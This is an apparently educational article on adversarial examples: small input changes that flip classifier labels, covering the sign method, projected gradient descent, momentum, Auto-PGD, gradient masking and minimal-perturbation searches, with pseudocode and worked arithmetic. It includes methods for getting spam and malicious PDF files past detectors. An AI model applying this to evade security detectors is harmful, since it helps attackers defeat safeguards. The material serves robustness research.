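# Small input changes that flip a classifier's label while the property is absent

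## The label, the property and the boundary between labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier sorts pictures by the object in them. To train a classifier, a procedure adjusts many numbers inside the program until its output agrees with a large collection of examples that people have labelled. Trained classifiers can be very accurate on new examples, but researchers have known since 2004 that a deliberate search can often find a small change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it, sometimes with high confidence. They call the changed input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture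 that looks identical to the human eye.

### From a list of numbers to a confidence score

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers. Much of the early work used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it becomes a list of 784 brightness values. A PDF file can become a list of keyword counts. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines the classifier as a function f from such lists to the class numbers 1 to k. In a deep neural network, f is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function to the result.

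The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a picture gets the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich". The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The label is "cat" and the confidence is 66.5%. If a change to the picture raises the ostrich logit from 0 to 6 without changing the other two, the label becomes "ostrich" and the confidence becomes 97.6%.

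The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Because the probabilities always add up to 100%, even a picture of grey static gets a label, unless the designers have added a class for "none of these". A classifier is calibrated if, for example, its labels with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and one has to measure whether they are.

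Many searches also use the gradient of a score with respect to the input. The gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which the score rises when that number rises and the others stay fixed. For the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ the gradient is (2, −3, 0.5), so adding 0.1 to x₁ and subtracting 0.1 from x₂ raises the score by 0.5. This gradient is the same for every input because the score is a weighted sum. In a neural network the gradient differs from input to input, and a computer calculates it layer by layer with the chain rule. A search changes the input while the weights stay fixed, but training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights on fixed examples.

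### The label and the property

A label is meant to indicate a property of the input, for instance that a picture shows a cat or that a file carries an attack. The computation above depends on that property only through the training examples, which people labelled after looking at the pictures or examining the files.

Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the classifier's output departs from the training labels. Engineers then test the classifier on examples they kept aside. Serban and colleagues spell out the assumption behind this test, that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. A good test result is therefore evidence about inputs like the sampled ones. An input that nobody sampled adds nothing to the loss. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) points out that training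 leaves the score relatively unconstrained in regions where data hardly ever occur, and that a small training set makes this worse.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) goes further, concluding from the early findings that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. That may well be true, but adversarial examples alone do not prove it. A classifier could in principle follow the property closely on nearly every natural input and still mislabel kinds of input that almost never occur naturally.

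To call a label wrong, one needs a way to check for the property without relying on the classifier. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines an adversarial example partly by reference to the task's "oracle", the source of correct answers. For pictures, the oracle is usually a person looking at them. Hardly anyone would dispute the answer for a clear photograph with an invisible change, but larger changes can make the correct answer harder to determine.

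A flip is a change of label caused by changing the input without changing the property. Every flip from a right label to a wrong one falsely indicates that the new label's property is present, as when a classifier labels a slightly altered picture of a cat "ostrich".

A two-class detector's label can be flipped in either direction. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, define the false positive rate as the share of legitimate mail classified as spam, and the false negative rate as the share of spam classified as legitimate. Spammers want false negatives. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in effect sought them too when they altered photographs of cars until a car detector no longer recognised them. A missed car is as much a flip as an "ostrich" label on a picture with no ostrich, because "no car" is also a claim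 about the picture. An adversary may also want false positives, a variant that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, mention as future work.

### Boundaries and the size of a change

Biggio and colleagues describe a detector with a single score g(x). It labels a file malicious when g(x) is zero or more, and legitimate when it is below zero. The inputs at which g(x) equals zero form the decision boundary. With more than two classes, the decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two labels tie for the highest logit. The tied labels have equal confidence there, so neither can be above 50%.

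The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, entry by entry. A norm measures its size, and four norms are in common use. Take an input with four entries and the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length, √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
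| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

ℓ0 is called a norm but strictly isn't one, because doubling a perturbation leaves its ℓ0 size unchanged. The four sizes can differ widely when the input has many components. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, an ℓ2 size of 0.28, an ℓ1 size of 7.84 and an ℓ0 size of 784.

The largest perturbation that a search may use is its budget, ε, which is hard to interpret without knowing the norm that measures it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) explains that in images, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits tend to spread a slight change over all pixels, which looks like a faint blur if it is visible at all. An ℓ1 limit concentrates the change on a few pixels and leaves salt-and-pepper specks. Most searches must also respect limits on each entry. For example, a pixel cannot be brighter than white, and in a PDF file it is easy to add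 a keyword but hard to remove one without damaging the file.

An untargeted search succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted search must reach the one the attacker chose beforehand. Biggio and Roli call these error-generic and error-specific attacks, because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples. The untargeted search is never harder, because any input that reaches a chosen wrong label also solves the untargeted search. A two-class detector has only one wrong label, so the two searches are the same.

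### Two problems for a search to solve

One way to set the task is to fix the budget and push the wrong label as far as it will go. In Biggio and Roli's formulation, with k for the true class of the original input x and f₁, f₂ and so on for the scores of the classes, an untargeted search looks for the changed input x′ that solves

maximise (highest fₗ(x′) among the classes l ≠ k) − fₖ(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

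where d is the distance in the chosen norm. The quantity on the left is negative while the label is right and positive once it is wrong. For a targeted search one maximises the score of the chosen label minus the highest score among the rest.

The other way is to fix the result and look for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues state the problem for an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen label l:

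minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here r is the perturbation and ‖r‖₂ is its ℓ2 norm. The problem usually cannot be solved exactly for a neural network, so in practice a search returns a small perturbation that is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

The earlier weighted sum shows how the two problems relate. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ is zero or more, and the sum for some input is 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the search can lower x₁ and x₃ by 0.2 each and raise x₂ by 0.2. This reduces the sum by 0.2 × (2 + 3 + 0.5) = 1.1, to −0.1, so the detector no longer raises an alarm. The smallest sufficient change is just over 1/5.5, or about 0.18 per entry, which puts the sum just below zero.

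An input that only just crosses the boundary gets its new label with low confidence, and Biggio and colleagues note that a defender can undo such a flip by shifting the threshold slightly. They therefore prefer the first problem, in which the search continues past the boundary for as long as the budget allows. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A minimal change shows how sensitive a classifier is, but to measure the damage a determined attacker can do, they recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget.

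Both problems start from a real input whose property is known. A search can also start from random noise or a blank image and change it to raise the score of a chosen label. The result is a fooling input if the classifier assigns that label with high confidence but people still see nothing in the image that matches it. Because there is no original input to stay close to, a distance limit plays no role in keeping the property absent.

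### Spam filters, PDF files and ostriches

The first published work of this kind concerned email. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts two tests that he presented at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through the filter. When he used feedback on which messages had arrived, he found a small set of words that got spam through, but finding them took 10,000 messages to a single user, and he considered the method impractical.

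In the same year, Dalvi and colleagues studied an attacker with full knowledge of a naive Bayes filter, which in effect adds up one weight per word and compares the total with a threshold. They computed the "minimum cost camouflage", the least change that makes the filter accept a message, which is an early form of the minimum-change problem. Of 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. A filter they rebuilt to anticipate this exact strategy missed only 93, so the result did not prove that spam filtering was hopeless. Lowd and Meek found the following year that an attacker who could send test messages to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through with 30 well-chosen words, while random dictionary words made messages look more like spam.

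These filters were linear, meaning their scores were weighted sums, and some researchers hoped that classifiers with curved boundaries would hold up better. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov in which the most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector. Biggio and Roli object that the attack had been designed for linear classifiers, and they asked what would happen if the attack followed the gradient of the non-linear score instead.

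Biggio and colleagues tried this in 2013 on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, letting the search only add keywords. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Detectors with curved boundaries took more additions to fool. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the search little direction to follow. Adding a term that drew the search towards known harmless files got many more malicious files past the detector. In a small MNIST demonstration in the same paper, a "3" gets the label "7" under an ℓ1 limit, although the final image only weakly resembles a 7.

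Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject later that year for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest changes that would alter a label because they expected these to be meaningful, such as a different background or shape. The changes were almost invisible. They found such changes for every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled every original correctly and every altered version "ostrich".

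The paper's comparison with random noise indicates that the direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) made one small network trained on MNIST misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

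The perturbations also worked, to some extent, on networks that were not used to find them. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the test images that had been altered to make the first one fail. Enlarging the perturbations to a size of 0.1 raised this error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

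## Small steps along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues found that a network that made no mistakes under random noise failed on every training image under smaller perturbations in well-chosen directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. When a score is a weighted sum of many inputs, changes that are individually too small to see can add up to a large change in the score if they all push it the same way. They used this idea to design a search for such perturbations that needs only one gradient, and the most widely used later searches repeat its step many times.

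### How tiny changes add up

A digital image usually stores each pixel value in 8 bits, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should ignore a perturbation whose entries are all below that precision. But these small changes can add up in a weighted sum. If the input has n entries, the weights have average magnitude m, and every entry moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is ε however many entries there are, but its effect on the sum grows in proportion to n.

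A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose a detector's score s is a weighted sum of these inputs plus a constant, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. The detector computes the probability that the property is present as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is what softmax gives for the logits s and 0. One picture has a score of −5, so the detector gives the property a probability of 0.7%.

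If we raise every input with a positive weight by 8/255 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount, each change adds 0.1 × 8/255 = 0.00314 to the score, assuming that no input reaches pure black or white. Together the changes add 9.64, which brings the score to 4.64 and the detector's confidence that the property is present to 99.0%. A change of 4.15/255 per input would have been enough to reach the boundary.

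If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00314 × √3,072, or about 0.17, so the score stays close to −5. Reaching the boundary would take a sum almost 29 standard deviations from the average. Aligned signs change the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much as random signs typically do. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388, because it grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

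Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a classifier of this kind, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original MNIST images, and 99% after they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the damaging direction. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink.

### The one-step sign method

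A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves roughly like one. Let J(x, y) be the loss for an input x with the true label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives the true label. Let g be the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation η,

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

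An ℓ∞ budget lets each ηᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do. The search can therefore make each product as large as possible on its own, with ηᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and ηᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The estimated loss then rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), and no other perturbation within the budget does better on this estimate. The changed input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

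The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the most damaging perturbation exactly for logistic regression, but for other classifiers it is only as accurate as its linear estimate of the loss.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbed input is x + ε · g/‖g‖₂, because a step of fixed length increases the loss most when it points along the gradient g. A targeted search instead computes the loss for a chosen wrong label and steps against the gradient of that loss, which makes the label more probable.

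The paper's demonstration used a picture of a panda and GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The budget was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reproduces the pictures with a caption that gives the network's labels as "panda" with 57.7% confidence for the original and "gibbon" with 99.3% for the altered picture.

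One picture that the classifier originally labeled with fairly low confidence is little evidence of how well the method works in general. Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the method on whole test sets. In the maxout networks in the table, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
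| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 0.1 in the last row applies to preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable to the MNIST budget.

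Training with random noise barely protected the MNIST network. When the researchers trained it on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the sign-method images. This is expected under the linear argument, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so the training images rarely include a damaging change.

### Repeating the step

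The obvious extension is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. For an image X with pixel values from 0 to 255 it runs as follows:

```
start:    X' = X
repeat min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) times:
    gradient:  g = gradient of J(X', y) with respect to X'
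    step:      X' = X' + 1 · sign(g)
    clip:      bring every pixel back between X − ε and X + ε,
               and between 0 and 255
return X'
```

Each step changes a pixel by at most one brightness level. With a budget of 8 levels, the search takes 10 steps, so a pixel can reach the edge of its allowed range with two steps left. Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps by rule of thumb, so that the search could reach the edge without too much computation.

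"Adversarial examples in the physical world" introduces a targeted method. On ImageNet, which has many similar classes, an untargeted search may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted method picks the label to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original picture, then changes the picture in small steps to make that label more likely. This produces stranger mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

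Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point and can run several times from different starts. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard search. The method raises the loss, but it is called "descent" because optimisation problems are usually framed as lowering a quantity, and raising the loss is equivalent to lowering its negative.

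```
repeat for each restart:
    start:       x' = x + a random perturbation within the budget
    repeat T times:
        gradient:    g = gradient of J(x', y) with respect to x'
        step:        x' = x' + α · sign(g)
        projection:  replace x' by the nearest allowed input
        stop early if the label is wrong and a bare flip is enough
return the x' with the highest loss found
```

With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is the same clipping as before. With an ℓ2 budget, it scales any perturbation longer than the budget down to that length. If the budget is 0.25 and the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, the projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2). The early stop is optional, and a search for high confidence in the wrong label runs without it.

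For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used a budget of 8 and 7 steps of 2. Their hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of 2. In each case the steps add up to more than the budget, so the search has room to correct bad steps.

Restarts matter because the loss can have many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers it. To see how serious this problem was, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no search relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

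### Why many small steps beat one large one

A toy classifier has two inputs, a and b, and its label flips where the product a·b exceeds 1. The search for an input that flips the label starts at (0.5, 0.2), where the product is 0.1. The gradient of the product is (b, a), which is (0.2, 0.5) at the start and has a length of 0.539. If the gradient stayed constant, raising the product by the missing 0.9 would take a step of length 0.9/0.539 = 1.67 along it.

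A single step of that length lands at (1.12, 1.75), where the product is 1.96. The linear estimate overshoots badly because the product rises faster as a and b grow. The step crosses the boundary earlier, at a distance of about 1.01.

Taking ten steps of length 0.1, and recomputing the gradient before each one, works better. The first step mostly increases b, because b has the larger entry in the gradient. As b gets closer to a, the two entries become more equal and the path bends. The label flips at the tenth step, at (1.09, 1.00), a distance of 0.99 from the start. The nearest point on the boundary is (1.09, 0.91), at a distance of 0.93. Much of the difference comes from the last step, because the path crosses the boundary partway through it, about 0.933 from the start. DeepFool and other searches for the smallest change also use such linear estimates of where the boundary lies.

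The small steps also work better when both searches have the same ℓ2 budget. With a budget of 0.95, one full-length step along the first gradient reaches a product of only 0.92 and does not change the label, while ten steps of 0.095 reach 1.02 and flip the label.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) found that the iterated sign method flipped more labels than the one-step method on four ImageNet networks. On Inception v3, one step flipped the labels of 72.3% of the images, and the iterated method flipped all of them. On the other three networks, one step flipped between 55.3% and 72.9%, and the iterated method flipped at least 98.6%.

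A larger budget does little to improve the single-step method until the changes become very large. Kurakin and colleagues tested single-step and iterated methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One step roughly halved Inception v3's accuracy at a budget of 2 out of 255, but accuracy then stayed at about that level until the budget reached 32. It approached zero only near 128, where people can't recognise the pictures either. The iterated methods made finer changes and caused more errors at moderate budgets.

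In *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) trained an MNIST network on a mixture of original and one-step adversarial examples. The network correctly labelled 98.65% of new one-step examples, but only 2.16% of examples made in ten smaller steps. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern with large perturbation budgets. They explained that the one-step method produces a very restricted set of examples, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else. With small budgets, they found that the loss was often close enough to linear for one step and PGD to produce similar inputs.

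*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption more directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, but the gradient can change from one region to the next. The straight path from an image to its one-step adversarial version crossed many of these regions, and more of them than a path of the same length in a random direction. This is evidence against the claim that the network is linear around an input. A single sign step may still work if most entries of the gradient keep their sign across regions, and recomputing the gradient corrects the entries that change.

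### Momentum and automatic step sizes

A search that follows only the latest gradient can zigzag. Dong and colleagues reduce this with momentum, a running sum of past gradients. At each step, their method scales the new gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, then adds it to the previous sum multiplied by a decay factor μ. The sign of each entry in the result sets the direction in which that pixel moves. Setting μ = 0 gives the plain iterated method. If a pixel's scaled gradient entry is 0.003 in the first step and −0.001 in the second, the plain method reverses that pixel's direction in the second step. With μ = 1, the sum is still 0.002, so the pixel keeps moving the same way.

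Momentum made almost no difference against the network the search had access to. The plain method flipped at least 98.6% of the images on each of the four networks, and the version with momentum stayed within 0.1 percentage points of it. Momentum did help the images transfer to a network that the search had not used. Dong and colleagues found that images made against Inception v3 fooled the related Inception v4 in 22.8% of cases without momentum and 48.8% with it. They suggest that the plain method settles into poor local maxima that are specific to one network.

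The step size is harder to get right. If the steps are too small, the search ends before it reaches the boundary. In the two-input example, ten steps of 0.05 cover at most 0.5 of the required 0.93. Steps that are too large can make the search jump back and forth across a maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute some of PGD's failures to fixed step sizes. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows.

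APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Each new point combines 75% of the move that PGD would make with 25% of the previous move, and APGD projects the result back into the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it checks whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores for a long time before the first check, and later checks are closer together.

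APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since, which prevents the search from going in circles. After halving, APGD continues from the best point it has found. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD plus momentum on four networks, two of them from Mądry and colleagues. All four had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs that a search finds anew as the network changes. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. At every size, PGD tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD reached. The similar losses in the 100,000-start experiment therefore do not prove that PGD had come close to the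 highest attainable loss, because a limitation shared by all the runs could also make them end at similar values.

### How much smaller steps help

Smaller steps follow the curve of the loss more closely, but the benefit soon levels off. Liu and colleagues split a perturbation of fixed total size into N equal steps and varied N. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell below 10%, the rate expected from guessing, once N exceeded 4. Networks trained on iterated adversarial examples stayed more accurate, but their accuracy also stopped falling at about 5 steps on MNIST and 10 on Fashion-MNIST.

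The same three researchers, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, extended the test to CIFAR-10 in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020). They divided the error rate at each N by the error rate at 30 steps. On all three datasets, and for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the ratio levelled off at around five steps.

These tests are limited because they take N steps of ε/N each, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it the same way, and the search can never fully undo an early mistake. Adding steps without shrinking them lets the search travel further. When Mądry and colleagues went from 7 to 20 steps of size 2 against their CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. Their MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps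 with 20 restarts.

Croce and Hein found that the loss leveled off after a few steps at every fixed step size except the smallest. The smallest steps kept raising the loss for longer but did not end with better results. We therefore learn little about the strength of a search from a report that a classifier withstood a thousand steps, unless the report also gives the step size and the loss.

### Losses that stop giving directions

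A search can fail even with well-chosen steps if the gradient of the loss no longer provides a useful direction. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true label's logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to that label. The derivative with respect to each other logit is the probability of the corresponding label. When the classifier is almost certain of the true label, these derivatives are all close to zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the input. The loss is then called saturated.

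A sign step works with a very small gradient, but not with one that the computer has rounded to zero. If the true label's logit exceeds every other by at least 110, each other label has a probability of at most about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every entry of the gradient is then also zero, and the search does not move. The input may still be very close to the boundary, because large weights can produce a large gap between logits.

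Croce and Hein showed that the scale of a classifier's logits can keep projected gradient descent (PGD) from finding adversarial examples. On a published CIFAR-10 network, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD achieved little. They then divided all the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, which changes no labels, so the same adversarial examples still exist. PGD found many more of them after the division.

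A better repair is to use a loss that does not saturate, such as the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. This is the quantity that Biggio and Roli maximise, applied to logits. Croce and Hein call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who had also observed the vanishing gradients. Carlini and Wagner's three new searches succeeded on every attempt against defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier searches from 95% to 0.5%.

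The CW loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein remove this dependence with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

DLR = −(true logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

The logits 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ostrich", with "cat" as the true label, show what scaling does to each loss:

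| Loss | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 200, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| CW | −1 | −100 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Croce and Hein measured the effect of the loss and step size on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. They report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that the search cannot flip, so a lower figure means a stronger search. For the best fixed-step version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the CW loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. For APGD, which sets its step sizes automatically, the averages were 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Replacing cross-entropy therefore lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, and automatic step sizes lowered it by 1 to 2. Results varied widely between networks. The CW loss was up to 21% worse than DLR on one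 of them, and never more than 5% better.

### Gradients that a defence has made useless

Some defences remove the gradients that a search would follow but leave the boundary about as close to the inputs as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. A similarly flat score stalled the first gradient search on PDF detectors, but in many later cases the defence's design directly caused the masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found such designs in seven of the nine defences they examined. They sort the causes into three groups and describe a way around each.

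**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, for example, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the real defence when computing the label, but replace the operation with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Since rounding hardly alters a pixel, the stand-in can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more steps. Using the stand-in for the label as well worked much worse or failed.

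**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that add randomness, such as by randomly transforming each picture before the network receives it. A gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. At each step, the search can average the gradients from many draws to estimate the gradient of the average loss.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs the input through a long loop of computations, such as an optimisation that replaces each picture with a cleaned-up version. The chain rule then multiplies so many factors that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. To avoid the loop, an attacker can generate inputs with another function that produces only pictures the loop would leave unchanged, and differentiate through that function instead.

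Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that gradients may be masked:

- One-step searches succeed more often than iterated ones.
- Searches without access to the gradient do better than searches with it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient searches miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget does not bring success on every input.

The last sign follows from arithmetic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the search may change each by more than 0.5, it can turn every picture into the same grey image, from which no classifier can recover every original's label. Mądry and colleagues used this to question an evaluation by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 0.7. They had tested their network only with the one-step method.

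If one of the signs appears, the search probably needs repair, but the absence of all of them is weaker evidence that the search works. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, a paper on defences that inject random noise into the network. They argue that a defence can pass all five checks even when most of its apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

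## Finding the smallest change that flips the label

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within a perturbation budget fixed in advance. If it flips a label with a budget of 8/255, the decision boundary may still be much closer to the original input than that. To find out how close, a search has to minimise the size of the perturbation that flips the label. Knowing the exact minimum would show whether a flip is possible at any given budget, because every larger budget allows one and no smaller budget does.

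### Why the smallest flip is harder to find

When the size of the perturbation is limited, a search can enforce the limit by shortening any perturbation that is too long. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a search for the smallest change can't use such a simple projection, because its constraint applies to the label. Moving an input to the nearest point that a network labels "ostrich" would require already having the solution.

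The smallest flip is also hard to recognise. Running the classifier on the changed input is enough to confirm a flip within a budget, but confirming that it is the smallest requires ruling out every closer input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore treat the distance a search returns as an upper bound on the true minimum. A lower bound requires a proof that no flip exists within some distance, an approach that Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much more difficult in practice.

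### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement that the label must change with a penalty for not changing it. As Carlini and Wagner write the method, for an image x and a chosen wrong label l, it looks for the perturbation r that solves

minimise c · ‖r‖₂² + loss(x + r, l), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and the constant c determines how heavily the size of the perturbation is weighted. Szegedy and colleagues solved this problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. They repeated the search with different values of c.

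An example with a single-number input shows why c matters. Suppose changing the input by r gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2 − 4r)), so the label flips at r = 0.5. With c = 4, the penalised sum is lowest at r = 0.33, which is too small to flip the label. With c = 0.5, it is lowest at r = 0.83, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling after the flip and a low c adds little penalty for the extra distance. The minimum is at r = 0.5 only when c = 2.

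The method would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has no separate valleys. A neural network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS can stop in the wrong valley and return a larger perturbation than necessary. The perturbations it found were still very small, averaging 0.0065 per pixel on 64 photographs, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

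### DeepFool

For a detector whose score is a weighted sum, a formula gives the smallest ℓ2 change exactly. Write the score as f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The boundary is then flat, its distance from x is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

For the detector 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃, ‖w‖₂² is 4 + 9 + 0.25 = 13.25. If the sum is 1 for an input, the perturbation is (−0.151, 0.226, −0.038), which has length 0.275.

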